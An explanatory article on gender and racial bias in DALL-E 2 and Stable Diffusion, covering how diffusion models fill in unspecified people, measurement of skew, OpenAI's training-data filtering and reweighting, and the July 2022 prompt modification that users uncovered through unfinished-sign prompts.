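# Bias in DALL-E 2 and Other Early Image Generators, and How Developers Tried to Correct It

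## How an image generator decides what an unspecified person looks like

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Two of these models, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, reached a wide public in 2022. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) puts DALL-E 2's users at over one million and Stable Diffusion's at over ten million. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own servers, so users could send it prompts but could not alter it. The makers of Stable Diffusion published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model produces, so anyone could download and change them.

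When a prompt was under-specified, meaning it mentioned a person but not that person's gender or race, both models filled in the missing details. For "a CEO" they mostly drew white men, and for "a nurse" they mostly drew women. These pictures may affect how viewers see the real world, since Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common different groups are. OpenAI and others tried to correct the pattern by changing different parts of the system, from the training images to the user's prompt. What each correction could achieve depends on how the system makes a picture.

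### From prompt to picture

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are both diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. In training, developers take an image and add random noise to it in small steps, typically a thousand, until only static remains. A neural network receives the spoiled image and learns to predict the noise in it. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure static and works backwards, subtracting some of the predicted noise at each step. In simplified notation, one step in the account by Shen and colleagues is

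$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,(x_t - b_t\,\hat{n}_t) + \text{fresh noise}$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, and $\hat{n}_t$ is the network's prediction of the noise in it. $b_t$ sets how much of that predicted noise to remove, and $a_t$ rescales the result. Both follow from how much noise training added at each step. The last term puts back a little randomness.

A network called a text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. The denoising network receives these embeddings along with the noisy image at every step, so the noise it predicts depends on the words. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for text and another for images, trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, then expands the result into pixels at the end.

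DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP more heavily. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, split the work into two stages. A model called the prior takes the caption $y$ and produces $z_i$, a CLIP embedding of an image that would fit the caption. A second model, the decoder, takes that embedding and produces the image $x$. The probability of an image given a caption is then the product of the two:

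$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z_i, y)\,P(z_i \mid y)$$

The preferred version of the prior is itself a diffusion model, but it removes noise from an embedding instead of from pixels. It generates two candidate embeddings and keeps the one that matches the text better. The decoder then starts from random noise and produces a 64-by-64-pixel image, which two further diffusion models enlarge to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side. Ramesh and colleagues trained these parts on about 250 million captioned images, and CLIP on a pool of about 650 million. OpenAI trained the production version on a larger dataset that it had filtered for aesthetic quality and safety.

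### Why "a CEO" becomes a particular person

A photograph of a face can't easily leave out gender or skin color, because it has to show skin of some color and a head with or without hair. When a prompt such as "a CEO" doesn't specify these details, the image generator has to supply them.

The starting noise determines what the person in a single picture looks like, and different noise would have given a different person. *Debias Anything*, a 2026 paper on correcting diffusion models, ran Stable Diffusion from six starting noises and got five men and one woman for "a face of a doctor", and six men for "a face of a firefighter". How often each kind of person turns up depends on training. A diffusion model learns to approximate the distribution of its training images, so if most pictures with a given sort of caption show men, most of the pictures it generates for that sort of prompt will too.

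In DALL-E 2, the prior probably determines much of an unspecified person's appearance, because the image embedding it produces carries the main content of the scene and the decoder fills in lesser details. However, Ramesh and colleagues did not test this for gender or race, and they called for more research on how the two-stage design affects the biases a model learns.

There is direct evidence for Stable Diffusion because its training images are public. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Seshadri, Singh and Elazar wrote four prompts that named no gender for each of 62 occupations, generated 500 images per prompt, and compared them with training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation. Women appeared in 25% of the training images for "engineer" but only 10% of the generated ones. They measured amplification as how much further the generated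 images were from an even split than the training images were. For engineers this was 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points, and the average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

Captions explain most of the model's apparent exaggeration of its training data. Caption writers seem to mention gender more often when it is the less expected one. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption with an explicit gender word, compared with 30% of those showing men. A prompt without a gender word therefore resembles the captions of a more male set of pictures. For engineers, 10% of the training images whose captions don't mention gender show women, the same share the model drew, so the 15 points of amplification disappear when the comparison uses only those images.

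Seshadri and colleagues then compared the images only with captions that had no gender words and were worded much like the prompts, which reduced average amplification to 4.35 points. Using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced it to 0.68. Even in the narrowed comparison, some amplification remained unexplained for all four prompts, with more for two of them than for the others. The prompt's wording also mattered a good deal. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

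Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, studied the same question using far more words for people, about 3,700 in all, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, similar to the data behind Stable Diffusion. The researchers generated pictures for each word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. For the words common enough in the collection, they checked whether the share of women in the matching web images predicted the share in the generated pictures. A straight-line fit accounted for about 64% of the variation between words. This relation is strong but still only a correlation, and it leaves about a third of the variation to less direct effects of the data or to the model. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people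 who did not look white. OpenAI has not published DALL-E 2's training images, so outsiders cannot repeat either comparison on that model.

### Where the skew enters

Demographic skew is a gap between the mix of people in a set of images and some stated comparison mix. Its first source is the web. Girrbach and colleagues used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million people detected in LAION-400M, a dataset of web images. The classifiers labeled about 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest mixed or unclear. They labeled about 28% as white, roughly four times the share labeled as Black, the next largest group. They could not assign a race to more than half.

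Developers then filter the images they collect, and a filter can remove a larger share of one group than of another. In a test on the DataComp image collection, *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that a CLIP-based filter kept 28% of the images labeled male and 25% of those labeled female.

CLIP has its own associations, which matter for both generators because both depend on its embeddings. In *Evaluating CLIP*, an OpenAI study, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to label photographs of members of the US Congress. It applied "executive" and "doctor" disproportionately to the men. When the researchers lowered the confidence threshold for labels, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The top labels for both were sensible, such as "lawmaker", so the skew was mostly in the weaker associations. Those may still affect a generator's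 images when the prompt is vague, because the generator then has only the embedding to guide it.

Race shows a related asymmetry. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared how well CLIP matched each face to "a photo of a person" and to a caption that also named the person's race. For white faces, the plain caption matched better in 51%, 54% and 33% of cases across three datasets. For Black and Asian faces, the caption that named the race tended to match better. White thus comes closer than other groups to being CLIP's unstated default, although the 33% figure shows that this varies with the photographs. The problem has persisted beyond the early models, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examines it in two recent ones, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5.

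The last source is a setting. Diffusion models usually run with classifier-free guidance, in which the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The system takes the difference between them and multiplies it by a number $w$, the guidance scale:

$$\text{guided} = \text{without prompt} + w \times (\text{with prompt} - \text{without prompt})$$

At $w = 1$ this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values exaggerate whatever sets the prompt apart, which makes pictures sharper and more faithful to the prompt but less varied. Stable Diffusion 1.5 defaults to 7.5. If the training images of engineers show mostly men, a higher value tends to exaggerate that skew.

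In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this on newer models. They tested FLUX.2 on 33 occupations at five guidance scales, leaving the weights and prompt unchanged, and found an average gap of 15.9 percentage points between the highest and lowest share of women for an occupation. Guidance also pushed harder toward men than toward women. A higher scale raised the men's share in 96% of cases for jobs that men dominate in US statistics, but raised the women's share in only 40% of cases for jobs that women dominate. Kim and colleagues trace part of this difference to the empty prompt, which tends to produce pictures of women. Guidance subtracts the model's prediction for the empty prompt, and so steers the image away from women.

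DALL-E 2 may lose less variety than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model, when the decoder's guidance scale is raised. When Ramesh and colleagues raised it, GLIDE's pictures converged on one camera angle, color and size. DALL-E 2's did not, because the embedding had already fixed the content of the scene. But they tested this on a vase of roses, so the result may not apply to faces.

### Skew, stereotyping and the disparity score

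Skew concerns how many people of each group appear, while stereotyping ties a group to roles, settings, clothes or traits that the prompt did not request. Suppose ten pictures of "a nurse" show five men and five women, but all the men wear a doctor's white coat and all the women are cradling babies. Counting the men and women would show no skew relative to an equal mix, even though the pictures stereotype both groups.

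When an image generator draws one group too often for a prompt, it can also link that group to a stereotype. Smith and colleagues give the example of "a person stealing", a prompt for which a generator drew people with dark skin, linking them to crime. Web captions contain the same link. Girrbach and colleagues found that in LAION-400M, people who looked Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict, and people who looked Black about one and a half times as often.

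For skew, a common measure is the disparity score, which Shen and colleagues simply call "bias". It takes the share of each group in a set of images, finds the gap between every pair of groups, and averages the gaps. With $K$ groups there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so

$$\text{disparity} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{i<j} |\text{freq}(i) - \text{freq}(j)|$$

An equal mix scores 0. A set of ten images showing nine men and one woman scores |0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8. Four racial groups form six pairs, and the score is the average of the six gaps. If seven of ten people look white and one belongs to each of the other three groups, three gaps are 0.6 and three are 0, so the score is 0.3.

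The highest possible score is $2/K$, which is 1 for two groups and 0.5 for four, so a racial score of 0.4 is much worse than a gender score of 0.4. Small sets of images also look skewed by chance. A generator that drew men and women with equal probability would still score about 0.25 on average over sets of ten images, and about 0.1 over sets of 60, the number Shen and colleagues generated for each prompt when they measured gender.

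### Compared with what?

The disparity score treats equal shares as the standard. Choosing a different standard can change the verdict on the same images. The table illustrates this using only invented figures, for a set of 100 pictures of "a CEO" in which 70 people look white.

| Comparison mix | Share who look white | Verdict on the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of four groups | 25% | 45 too many |
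| People in that job in one country | 70% | No skew |
| World population | 15% | 55 too many |
| Training images captioned "CEO" | 80% | 10 too few |

The same pictures are badly skewed, perfectly representative, or an improvement on their source.

Each comparison measures something different. Comparing a model's output with its training data shows whether the model has added to the skew it learned from, which matters to a developer looking for the cause. But Seshadri and colleagues point out that a model that only preserves the skew of its data may still be undesirable. In their example of engineers, even this baseline moves from 25% women to 10% depending on which captions one selects. Workforce figures match something real, but they also reflect whatever kept people out of the job, and the prompt "a CEO" doesn't specify which country's workforce should apply. World population avoids favoring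 one country, but few workplaces have that mix. Equal shares are easy to state and check, but they depend on how many groups one recognizes, so splitting one group in two changes every target.

Shen and colleagues let the user set the target distribution, the mix that a correction aims to produce, because equality may not be the right aim in every context. This is sensible engineering, but whoever sets the target must still decide which mix is right. Smith and colleagues add that most studies name a target without specifying how close the results must come to it, so developers have no rule for when to stop.

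### Reading gender and race from a generated face

All these counts depend on a human rater or a classifier to sort the faces. The person in a generated picture does not exist and has no actual gender or race, so studies record perceived gender and perceived race, meaning those the rater or classifier assigns based on the image.

Human raters often disagree about the race of a person in an image. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 web images and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On race, the two raters' agreement was 0.654, and agreement between the raters and the classifier was almost the same, at 0.638, so a better classifier would not remove the problem. The raters disagreed most over who looked white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. Shen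 and colleagues found that classifiers also struggled with some of these distinctions, so they merged white, Middle Eastern and Latino into a single category. As a result, their counts cannot show whether a correction helped people who look Latino.

Perceived gender is easier to agree on, partly because most studies allow only two answers, which leaves out non-binary people. Seshadri and colleagues also excluded ambiguous faces, keeping an image only if their classifier gave one gender a probability of at least 0.9. That classifier, CLIP, is accurate on labeled photographs, but Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, so the classifier and the generator may share some errors. These problems would not explain away a gap as large as nine men to one woman, but they might explain a difference of a few percentage points between racial groups.

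### Where a developer can intervene

A developer who has chosen a target can change the training data, the model's weights, the sampling process or the prompt. The developer can add or remove training images, or reweight them so that some count more than others while the model learns. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, can adjust the weights to shift the mix the model produces. During sampling, the developer can steer the denoising as the picture forms. *Debias Anything* used this approach to turn three of the six firefighters into women while leaving their clothing, pose and background as they were. Software can also change the user's text before the image model receives it, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

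## DALL-E 2 before launch: a safety filter that removed women

OpenAI began letting outsiders use DALL-E 2 in April 2022. In "Risks and Limitations", a document published with the model, it acknowledged that DALL-E 2 had absorbed biases from its training data and that its pictures sometimes reinforced stereotypes. In June the company described a correction to the training data for a problem it had introduced itself. A filter meant to remove violent and sexual pictures had also removed a larger share of the pictures of women than of men.

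### What OpenAI disclosed in April 2022

OpenAI illustrated the bias with pictures made from short prompts. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reported that "CEO" produced only white-looking men in business suits, while "nurse" and "personal assistant" produced women. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reprinted OpenAI's pictures of lawyers and flight attendants as further examples of gender and racial bias. *A Solution to DALL·E 2's AI Bias Problem*, a page by the AI data supplier Centific, said that "flight attendant" produced only women and "a builder" produced men.

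In a passage that Centific reprints, OpenAI said that the harm from bias is hard to measure because bias depends heavily on context, and that the company wanted to give users concrete illustrations instead. A few sets of pictures can show that a skew exists but not how large it is, and they make a poor baseline for judging a later correction. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Vox that the field had no agreed standard for measuring such bias.

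The same passage covers biases that came from the preview program rather than the model. OpenAI decided who got access, which risks to address first and which prompts to block. It considered its safety analysts less able to judge pictures from other countries because they worked mostly in the United States and it had hired them partly for their English. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists OpenAI's document, one of the earliest records of the problem, among its reports on bias in DALL-E 2.

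In February, before the preview, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in the system, a practice known as red teaming. One of their main suggestions was to give the first version only to trusted users, which OpenAI followed. According to Vox, the roughly 400 people who had access at first were OpenAI employees, board members, and academics and artists the company had picked. They could not use the pictures commercially. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that nobody had a foolproof answer to bias, and that much of the work at that point was being open with users about the remaining limitations.

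The company also asked these users not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces, and to report problematic ones. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022), published on May 18, reported that OpenAI believed this had limited the harm, and that it would keep the rule while adding up to 1,000 users a week. By then users had made more than three million pictures, and OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared as possible violations of its content policy. That figure is little evidence about demographic skew, because a picture of a white male executive breaks no content rule, however many similar pictures the model produces. The rule about faces could limit the spread of skewed pictures, but it did not change what the model produced.

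In April, an OpenAI spokesperson told Vice that the company was working to measure how its models pick up biases and would explore whether tools such as fine-tuning could help with particular ones.

### How OpenAI filtered the training images

*DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations*, which OpenAI posted on June 28, 2022, describes how the company prepared the model's training data. OpenAI collected hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, built classifiers to detect graphic violence and sexual content, and removed the images they flagged. The company wrote that without this step, the model would learn to make explicit pictures on request and might even make them in response to innocent prompts.

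OpenAI had used the method before, on GLIDE, the image generator that preceded DALL-E 2. *GLIDE* (2021) explains that OpenAI began looking for pictures of violent objects by using CLIP to search the dataset for words such as "weapon". For DALL-E 2, OpenAI wrote a definition of each category and gathered a few hundred images that fit it and a few hundred that did not. It trained a first classifier on these examples, then improved it by having people label images that the classifier was likely to get wrong.

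The classifier had flagged some of these images. OpenAI set it to flag almost anything suspicious, so the people checking the flagged images saw mostly harmless ones, and training on their corrections reduced false alarms. To find offending images that the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it on different portions of the labeled data. The company noted which known violations these versions tended to miss, then searched the unlabeled collection for similar-looking images, which people also labeled.

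When OpenAI ran the classifiers over the whole dataset, it again set them to flag too much rather than too little. It reasoned that a developer can teach a model something new by adding data later, but has much more trouble removing something the model has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the content policy. The filters' effect on the mix of people therefore depended heavily on which harmless images they removed.

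### Two versions of GLIDE

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content, as intended, but its output was also more skewed. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced images of men almost exclusively. Vox had already reported the trade-off behind this result. OpenAI wanted to remove sexual content partly because it could do disproportionate harm to women, but removing it left fewer pictures of women overall, a different harm that Vox called erasure.

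The filtered model in this comparison is different from "GLIDE (filtered)", the version of GLIDE that OpenAI released to the public in December 2021. *GLIDE* reports that the researchers tried to remove every image containing a person from the public version's training data, so that version could not have been used to test how a model draws executives.

Ramesh and colleagues built DALL-E 2's decoder by modifying GLIDE's design to also take in a CLIP image embedding. But GLIDE has no prior, the stage in DALL-E 2 that probably determines much of a person's appearance when the prompt doesn't specify it. The same filtered data could therefore have had a larger or smaller effect on DALL-E 2 than on GLIDE, and OpenAI published no matching comparison for DALL-E 2.

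OpenAI also gave no count of the pictures it generated for "a ceo". The filters looked only at images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI checked the effect on a larger scale by comparing how often words such as "parent", "woman" and "kid" appeared in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14%, and that of "man" by 6%.

These figures match the direction of the change in the pictures, but the change in the pictures was much larger. If the two words had been equally common in the original captions, "woman" would make up 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94), or about 48%, of their combined uses after filtering. A drop from 50% to 48% seems too small to explain the loss of nearly all the women from a set of generated executives. The filter may have removed women from business pictures at a much higher rate than from the collection as a whole, or the model may have exaggerated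 a small change in its data, as classifier-free guidance can do. OpenAI's published numbers aren't enough to tell which happened.

Counting caption words is also an imperfect way to count people, and OpenAI called the word counts a proxy. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions in Stable Diffusion's training data tend to mention gender more often when it is unexpected for the job. If the filter removed a picture of a woman captioned "a nurse at work", the count of "woman" would not change.

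### Why the filter removed more women

OpenAI offered two explanations, and both could be true. One concerns the images on the web. Even if a collection contains as many women as men, it may show women in sexualized contexts more often. A filter that made no mistakes would then still remove more women. With 1,000 pictures of each, 140 sexual pictures of women and 60 of men, a perfect filter would leave 860 women and 940 men. (These counts are invented to match the 14% and 6%.)

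The other explanation is that the classifiers themselves were biased because of how OpenAI had defined the categories or built them, despite its efforts to avoid this. In that case, the filter would remove ordinary pictures of women but keep similar pictures of men.

Outsiders cannot test OpenAI's classifiers, but Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three others that researchers have used to filter image datasets or generated pictures. (NSFW, "not safe for work", is internet shorthand for sexual or otherwise offensive material.) They ran the classifiers on two sets of images that contained people but nothing unsafe, so every flag was a mistake. One set came from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images, and the other from MSCOCO, a collection of labeled photographs. The table gives the percentage of images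 each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Conceptual Captions, women | Conceptual Captions, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The gap varied greatly with the classifier and the images, and in one case it almost disappeared. The worst result came from a classifier built on CLIP's image embeddings. It flagged nearly one in five web images of women, but only one of 11,685 control images without people. At those rates, filtering the Conceptual Captions images would lower the share showing women from about 36% to 32%.

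Leu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the classifiers. Women's faces influenced all three, especially the CLIP-based classifier with the large gap. In one picture, that classifier responded mainly to a woman's face, although the man next to her had much more exposed skin. Many of the flagged women were eating, playing sports or posing for the camera. Few men were flagged, and a good part of them had traits that people associate with femininity. These results make OpenAI's second explanation plausible, but they don't establish how much it contributed to the 14%. The classifiers were different from OpenAI's, and the test contained no sexual images, so it could not measure whether such images show women more often.

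The audit also found that the same CLIP-based classifier wrongly flagged 8.4% of the web images showing people with lighter skin and 1.9% of those showing people with darker skin. A filter like this could make a dataset more male and slightly less white. Leu and colleagues treat the skin-color result with caution because they had about eight times as many images of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people. OpenAI reported caption counts for "woman" and "man" but none for words about race, so the effect of its own filters on racial representation is unknown.

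Developers can cause the same problem by filtering finished pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 as distributed by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, includes the CLIP-distance classifier as a safety checker, which replaces a flagged picture with a black one. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) found that a filter for sexual content flagged 4.8% of generated pictures of people perceived as one gender and 3.1% of those perceived as the other. The paper also proposes a rule for balancing pictures after they are generated. If eight of ten pictures show only men and two show women, the system would discard three of the pictures of men at random and generate replacements until the set was balanced.

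### Giving the remaining images different weights

Loosening the filter would have brought back pictures of women, but also some of the content OpenAI wanted to keep out. The company instead kept the filtered dataset and reweighted it, aiming to roughly match the mix of content in the original data.

OpenAI explained the idea with an invented dataset in which half the photos show cats and half show dogs. The filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so two-thirds of the remaining photos show cats. A model trained on them would probably draw too many cats. Counting each dog photo twice would restore the balance, and multiplying its training loss by 2 has the same effect. The training loss is the error that training tries to reduce, so an image whose loss has a larger multiplier has more influence on what the network learns. For a diffusion model, the loss measures how badly the network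 predicted the noise in an image.

With real data, nobody can list every kind of picture that a filter might have thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to estimate the weights automatically, adapting a method that other researchers had published in 2019. It drew images equally from the original and the filtered datasets and trained the classifier to guess which dataset each came from. If the filter had removed many images of a certain kind, that kind would be more common in the original dataset, and the classifier would lean toward "unfiltered" when it saw one. The weight for an image is

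$$w(\text{image}) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, and so a 0.2 probability of coming from the filtered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Because the classifier was trained on equal numbers of images from both datasets, this ratio estimates how much more common that kind of image is in the unfiltered data than in the filtered data. Weighting images by it should undo the filter's effect on the mix.

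In the cats and dogs example, dogs make up 1/2 of the original photos and 1/3 of the filtered ones, so the formula gives each dog photo a weight of (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5. Cats make up 1/2 of the original photos and 2/3 of the filtered ones, so each cat photo gets a weight of (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75. Each dog photo therefore counts twice as much as a cat photo, which restores the original balance. The table shows the calculation for a collection of 400 photos.

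| | Original photos | After the filter | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 200 | 100 | 0.75 | 75 |
| Dogs | 200 | 50 | 1.5 | 75 |

The weights still add up to 150, the number of photos left, so they change the balance without changing the overall size of the loss.

The correction for gender could be much smaller on average. To restore the original ratio of "woman" to "man", images captioned "woman" would need about 0.94 / 0.86, or 1.09 times, the weight of images captioned "man". Individual images could still have much higher or lower weights, because OpenAI's classifier based them on each picture's content, not a gender label.

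### Why a better classifier would have failed

OpenAI did not want this classifier to be too accurate, because one that learned exactly which images the filter removes could not correct the mix. In the example, 150 of the 400 photos survive, so each surviving photo, cat or dog, makes up 1/400 of the original dataset and 1/150 of the filtered one. A classifier that recognized survivors perfectly would give them all the same weight, 150/400, and the model would still learn from twice as many cats as dogs.

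The classifier has to recognize that a picture shows a dog, and that dogs became rarer, without knowing whether the filter would have removed that particular picture. OpenAI therefore used a linear probe on a small CLIP model. The probe learns only how much to multiply each number in the image's CLIP embedding by before adding them up. In the usual form of such a probe, the weight becomes

$$w(\text{image}) = e^{\,a \cdot f(\text{image}) + b}$$

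where $f(\text{image})$ is the embedding, and $a$ and $b$ are what the probe has learned. Such a simple classifier can pick up broad categories that CLIP already represents. It may miss a narrower loss, such as women disappearing from pictures of offices but not from pictures of families, unless the embedding happens to capture that combination.

Other limits follow from the formula. Reweighting can only give more weight to images that remain, so it cannot restore kinds of pictures that the filter removed completely. The remaining pictures of women may also differ from the removed ones, in clothing or setting for example. The highest weights go to images that most resemble the removed ones. Some of these would be ordinary pictures of women, but others might come close to the sexual or violent content the filter was meant to exclude. OpenAI did not report whether the reweighted model produced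 more explicit pictures than the filtered one.

### What the fine-tuning test found

OpenAI then fine-tuned its filtered GLIDE model with the new weights. On the skewed examples it had found earlier, the fine-tuned model behaved much more like the unfiltered model. OpenAI gave no numbers for this comparison. It also described results only for those examples, so it is hard to tell how well the improvement carried over to other prompts.

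As a broader check, OpenAI repeated its caption count, multiplying each use of a word by the weight of its image. The filter's effect shrank for most of the words it checked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer*, "woman" went from a 14% loss to a loss of about 1%, and "man" went from a 6% loss to a gain of about 1%. OpenAI's post gives the same figures but names "man" before "woman", which would assign the 14% loss to "man" and contradict the earlier part of the post. On either reading, the gap between the words narrowed from eight percentage points to two.

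The caption count is good evidence that the weights changed the training mix as intended, because the weights came from images alone and might not have improved the captions. But the count doesn't measure the pictures a model generates from that data, which can differ greatly from it. In the earlier comparison, a modest drop in mentions of women in the captions accompanied an almost complete loss of women among generated executives.

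OpenAI wrote that it both removed and reweighted images in DALL-E 2's training data, so it applied the correction to DALL-E 2 as well as GLIDE. However, it described only one fine-tuning run in the post, on the filtered GLIDE model. It also did not say whether the version in the April preview had been trained on reweighted data. If so, the model still produced the male executives shown in the risk document after the correction.

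Another step in preparing the training data may also have changed the proportion of women in it. To stop the model from copying its training images, OpenAI deleted near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, about five times the share that the safety filters removed. It tested how this affected copying and picture quality, and found that human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller dataset. However, it reported no counts of "woman" and "man" for this step. If the near-duplicates showed one gender more often than the other, deleting them would have changed the mix, but nobody outside OpenAI can determine in which direction.

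### A correction that aimed to restore the original skew

OpenAI used the unfiltered data as its target distribution, aiming to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model already drew more men than women for "a ceo", so even a complete correction would have left a male majority. OpenAI expected most of the remaining skew to come from the training data, and it called fixing the original dataset a difficult social and technical problem beyond the scope of the post.

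It was still reasonable to correct this part of the skew, because OpenAI had caused it, could measure it against a clear baseline, and did not have to decide what share of chief executives ought to be women. But the test is weak evidence for the common claim that fine-tuning corrected DALL-E 2. It used an earlier model and aimed only to undo a side effect of filtering, not to produce an equal mix or one that matched the world's population. In the same post, OpenAI listed fine-tuning and human feedback among the techniques in its wider work on bias, but did not describe using them on DALL-E 2.

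OpenAI later loosened its broad filters for DALL-E 3, partly to reduce the bias against images of women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). For DALL-E 2, it announced a separate correction on July 18, 2022, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. OpenAI applied this correction at the system level when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender.

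## July 2022: words added to DALL-E 2 users' prompts

On July 18, OpenAI announced a new technique that would make DALL-E's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It gave "firefighter" as an example of a prompt that would trigger the technique. Biased pictures flagged by preview users had helped the company design and evaluate the technique, but OpenAI did not explain how it worked. The earlier reweighting of the training data was meant to restore the mix of people in a web collection, whereas the new technique's target, the diversity of the world's population, came from outside the data.

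Two days later the company began inviting a million people from its waiting list and let users sell their pictures. OpenAI's launch post, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), listed the technique among the company's safety measures and gave "CEO" as an example. By September, more than 1.5 million people were making over two million pictures a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

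### What "12 times more likely" leaves out

The announcement offered one piece of evidence. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that DALL-E's images included people of diverse backgrounds once the technique was on. OpenAI did not give the share of users who had said so before. If it was 1%, the new share was 12%, and most users still saw no diversity. If it was 8%, the new share was 96%. The starting share cannot have been much above 8%, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. (If OpenAI was comparing odds instead of shares, a rise from 50% to 92% would also fit.)

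OpenAI also didn't say how many people took part, whether they were its own staff, or which prompts they judged. The question was loose enough that a set of four images, the number DALL-E 2 returned per prompt, might well count as including people of diverse backgrounds if it showed three white men and one Asian woman. A yes therefore doesn't show that the mix matched the world's population, which was the stated aim. OpenAI published no counts of perceived gender or race.

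The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* reported that the prompt "CEO" produced almost only white men before the update and a much more varied set of people after it. The size of the effect is less clear, and at least one later audit found that prompts of this kind still produced mostly white men.

### The unfinished signs

Users almost immediately began working out the method by asking for a sign without specifying its wording. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research typed "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". For "pixel art of a person holding a text sign that says", he got a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". A third prompt, for a stick figure in front of a sign, produced a man with the caption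 "BLACK MALE".

Andy Baio, a Twitter user, posted a similar experiment on the day of the announcement. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) reports that he used the prompt "a sign that spells" and got images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding words for gender or race to some prompts.

The trick works because the prompt "a person holding a sign that says" ends where the sign's wording should be. If software adds "black" to the end, the image model puts that word on the sign. If software adds "black" to an ordinary prompt such as "a firefighter", the word describes the person, and a user couldn't tell whether the person's appearance was due to the added word or to chance.

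Several users' images contained legible words, all about race or gender, that DALL-E 2 is unlikely to have made up by chance. Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless the prompt does. Offert and Phan also note that DALL-E 2 often produced a word's letters in the wrong order.

The signs also show that the software added the words at the end of the prompt, because if it had put "black" in front of "person", DALL-E 2 would have had no wording to put on the sign. The caption "BLACK MALE" suggests that the software could add a race and a gender together, and that its list included men as well as women.

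The pictures people shared don't show how often the software added words to prompts, because people chose striking ones. The Daily Beast said the telltale words appeared only occasionally. A sign without them could mean that the software had added nothing, or that the model had garbled the word beyond recognition.

### OpenAI's confirmation

An OpenAI spokesperson then told New Scientist that the company did modify "underspecified" prompts. When a prompt described a generic person without giving a gender or race, the system had DALL-E 2 add both, "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to DALL-E 2 to run its own tests.

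Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, objected to the secrecy. She told the magazine that unless developers are open about how they build such models, the public can't easily judge the models' quality or how much bias they have inherited, and can only speculate about what developers did and might have done better. The July 18 announcement supports her point, since it left users to infer the method from misprinted signs. Even the confirmation omitted the list of terms and the share of prompts that received one.

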